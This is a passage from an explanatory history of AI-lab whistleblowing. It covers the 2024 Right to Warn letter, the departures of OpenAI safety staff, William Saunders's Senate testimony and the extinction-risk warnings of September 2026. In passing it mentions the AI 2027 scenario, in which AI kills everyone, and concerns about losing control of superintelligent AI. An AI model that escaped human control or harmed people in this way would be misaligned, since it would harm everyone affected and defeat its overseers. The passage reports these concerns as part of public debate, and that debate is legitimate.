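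A spokesperson said that former employees had been able to sell their units on equal terms and that OpenAI did not expect this to change, but the company did not promise that critics could always sell. Still, five days of publicity had achieved more than the former employees could individually, because their contracts forbade them to tell one another what they had signed.

### The Right to Warn letter

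On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They thought that AI might bring unprecedented benefits, but that its risks ranged from deeper inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. They argued that outsiders could not judge these risks because the companies knew far more than they had to disclose. Employees could tell the public, but ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes. No law forbade a company to train a dangerous model or rush its tests, so an employee who reported either might have no protection.

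The signatories asked the companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking or blocking someone's equity.
2. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. They would let staff raise concerns in public too, as long as the staff protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

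The letter's fourth principle goes furthest, but the signatories limited it. They said employees should first use an adequate anonymous channel if their company has one, and should never reveal more than necessary. Until the company has such a channel, employees should be free to go to the public. This gave companies that dislike leaks a good reason to build one quickly. But the letter does not define an adequate channel or say who decides when it has failed, so an employee and a company could easily disagree about whether a disclosure was justified.

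Eleven of the thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI. Four still did, and all four signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had also worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee to sign by name. Kokotajlo and Saunders signed as former staff, and Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The anonymous signatures support the claim that people were afraid to speak, but readers cannot tell how senior those people were or what they knew.

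The letter describes no particular incident. The signatories were asking for a right to disclose information, so it would have been odd for them to disclose it first. But without examples, readers had to take their word that there was something important to reveal. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests that discontent was not widespread, since most employees seemed content after Altman's return and many outsiders wanted to work at OpenAI.

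Another difficulty is that the letter asks companies for voluntary promises while saying that nobody should rely on those companies to share information voluntarily. Legal protection would be more dependable. Senator Charles Grassley cited the letter when he wrote to OpenAI about its non-disclosure agreements, and a 2025 California law protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks.

### Had half the safety staff left?

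Kokotajlo told Fortune in August that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of AGI and that only about 16 remained. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported that nearly half had left. Besides Kokotajlo, she names ten people who left, including Sutskever, Leike, Schulman, Markov and Collin Burns, first author of the weak-to-strong paper. Adding Kokotajlo, Saunders, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov makes 14, which matches the drop from about 30 to about 16.

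The exact match may be luck, because the total depends on who is included. Mowshowitz also includes Ryan Lowe, which would make the total 15. Kokotajlo had no official list, and he had left four months earlier, so he was relying partly on friends who still worked there. But the weak-to-strong paper gives an independent check on part of the group. Seven of its twelve authors had left OpenAI within nine months of publishing it.

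OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the figures. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and that rigorous debate about risks was crucial. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee in May and added Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board in August. Some members of the old Superalignment team were doing similar work in other groups.

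Nobody has published a turnover rate for the rest of OpenAI, or for safety teams elsewhere, to compare with this loss. If an ordinary research team loses 20% of its members a year, a team of 30 would lose about four people in eight months. Losing 14 would take a rate of about 60% a year. So if Kokotajlo's count is roughly right, ordinary turnover probably doesn't explain the loss, though turnover across OpenAI may have been much higher than usual that year. Fortune (2024) reported in September that only three of OpenAI's eleven founders remained, one of them on leave. Murati and two senior research leaders resigned that month, and none of them worked mainly on safety.

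The reasons for the departures are harder to establish than their number. Kokotajlo described them as "people sort of individually giving up" but admitted he could not speak for everyone who left. He thought OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also complained that its communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which research on risks it published. Brundage's complaint about publishing limits two months later gives this some support, but he attributed the limits mainly to the attention OpenAI now attracted.

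Goldman argues that the loss of these researchers should matter even to those who think the danger is exaggerated, such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, because some of the best ways of stopping current models from writing malware or racist abuse came from people whose main interest was AGI. Leike himself had helped develop the training on human ratings that made ChatGPT possible.

### Saunders's testimony

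On 17 September 2024, Saunders testified to a Senate subcommittee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) also lists as witnesses Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, and Margaret Mitchell, who had put present harms first in her reply to the pause letter. Saunders told the senators that the witnesses had different worries but could agree on remedies.

William Saunders was far more forthcoming in his 2024 testimony than he had been in the spring. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* dates his resignation to February, when the old exit contracts were still in force. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he says he lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. He thought AGI, by OpenAI's definition, might plausibly arrive in as little as three years. He wrote that the Superalignment team had been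 working out its methods as it went along, "a terrifying prospect when catastrophic harm is possible", and that its leaders and many important researchers had resigned after struggling to get resources.

Saunders also described a specific failure to the senators, which the June letter had not done. He said that for long periods, he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. The charge is serious even to someone who dismisses the risk of losing control of AI, because a thief could remove a model's safeguards. It also makes Aschenbrenner's complaint about security more believable.

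Saunders's charge about testing was less specific. He said OpenAI had repeatedly put release dates ahead of rigour and might miss a dangerous ability in a later model. OpenAI's own tests had found that its newly released o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and Saunders called it the first system to show steps towards a biological weapons risk. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some of these tests. He asked Congress for independent testing before and after release, an oversight body, legal protection for whistleblowers and a clear government contact for them. In August, he and Kokotajlo had also written to California state senator Wiener that OpenAI's objections to SB 1047 "do not seem in good faith".

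### What the leavers did next

Several of the people who left OpenAI went on to build advanced AI elsewhere. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, and Fortune (2024) notes that Leike, his former co-leader, was by then working for Anthropic. Sutskever's company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, which would spare it the pressure for "shiny products" that Leike had complained about. Within a few months it raised $1 billion, or about $100 million per employee, and its investors will presumably want a return one day. Sutskever started the company, much as he had helped start OpenAI, because he considers the technology dangerous, but it is also one more competitor trying to build it.

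At Anthropic, Leike could continue the same research with colleagues who shared his priorities. Schulman joined him there but left in February 2025 for Thinking Machines Lab, which Murati had started and Weng also joined. So by 2025 a good deal of OpenAI's safety expertise had moved to its competitors. That may have made those competitors more careful, but it left fewer people inside OpenAI to object. Brundage advised most people who had the chance to work at OpenAI to take it, partly because he thought they could influence its culture.

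Kokotajlo chose to work outside the industry. In April 2025 his AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which companies use AI to automate their own research and reach superintelligence within about three years. In one of its two endings, the developers keep racing and the AI kills everyone. In the other, they slow down in time to keep control. The scenario turned his general fear about OpenAI into a sequence of events that readers could check against what happened, while few warnings from 2023 could be checked this way.

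That same month Kokotajlo, Saunders, Ngo, Campbell, Adler and seven other former employees asked a judge to hear them in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In their brief, they accused the company of abandoning the non-profit mission that had attracted them. Markov went further in a declaration, calling OpenAI's charter a "smoke screen" for recruiting idealistic people. OpenAI answered that its non-profit would remain, and that the company was adopting the same corporate form as Anthropic, where some of its critics now worked.

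### The warnings of September 2026

Anthropic faced a similar accusation on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that could improve itself. He said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives softened their language in public. Two days later the announcement had almost 160 million views, according to *Why the latest AI warning is hitting differently* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

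Coxon had worked on pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. His work made the models more capable, and he had not been on a safety team. He left the industry instead of moving to a company he trusted more. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. Coxon believed that researchers saw the danger and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

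Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly heading towards one.

Other researchers agreed with the warning, though most gave no probability. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects their posts. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who had also worked at Google DeepMind, called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know how likely literal extinction was, but that humanity would be quite lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, wrote that preventing AI from killing everyone had literally been his job. Christiano's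 warning about losing control of AI came out the same week.

Later that month the non-profit Palisade Research released video testimonies by current and former staff of OpenAI and DeepMind. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, reports that Neel Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, said the companies were racing one another "kind of blindfolded".

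Nanda had been the only current employee to sign the 2024 letter by name. Now many employees posted under their own names and criticised the companies they worked for. OpenAI had dropped its ban on criticism, and the attack on Hugging Face in July had made the danger easier for the public to imagine. Anthropic's staff had less to fear, since their employer had talked about extinction for years and was preparing to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The posts mostly expressed opinions and revealed no confidential test results, so they were not the kind of disclosure the 2024 signatories had wanted protected.

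Others had already given similar numbers to Hubinger's. Leike answered "10 to 90%" in 2023, while he led alignment at OpenAI, and the company admitted that summer that it had no way to control a superintelligence. But Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than a comparison with older ones suggests, because it covers only the death of everyone within ten years. Amodei's 2023 estimate of 10 to 25% included much milder disasters and had no time limit. Coxon said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but did not say how likely this was.

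Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Ontario, told Vennavally-Rao that the 10% figure felt like "a number thrown out for effect" and that he did not agree with it. He worried more about harms people already feel. He still thought Coxon's concerns were reasonable, but said he would be more alarmed if a plurality of employees shared them. Wang's remark about her peers suggests that many do, but people who agreed with Coxon had more reason to reply to him than people who did not. Nobody had surveyed the companies' staff on the question.

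Some people still suspected that the warnings were marketing, as they had in 2023. Drake Thomas of Anthropic answered that he would burn his equity to the ground for a 1% better chance of survival, and Zeteo asked whether he would still say so after the company went public. The question is fair, because he would lose nothing unless someone accepted the offer. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign in 2024 is better evidence of sincerity, since he expected to lose money by refusing. Coxon also made a sacrifice when he resigned, giving up a career in one of the best-paid industries in the world.

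Zeteo also asked why Hubinger had no plan when making one was his job. He may have lacked one because the problem is hard, not because he was lazy, but his admission makes it harder to explain why Anthropic was still building more powerful models. The usual explanation is that no company can stop alone. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind and took part in the Palisade project, told Reuters that the companies exaggerated this difficulty. He said, "If you're doing a very dangerous thing, you should just slow down."
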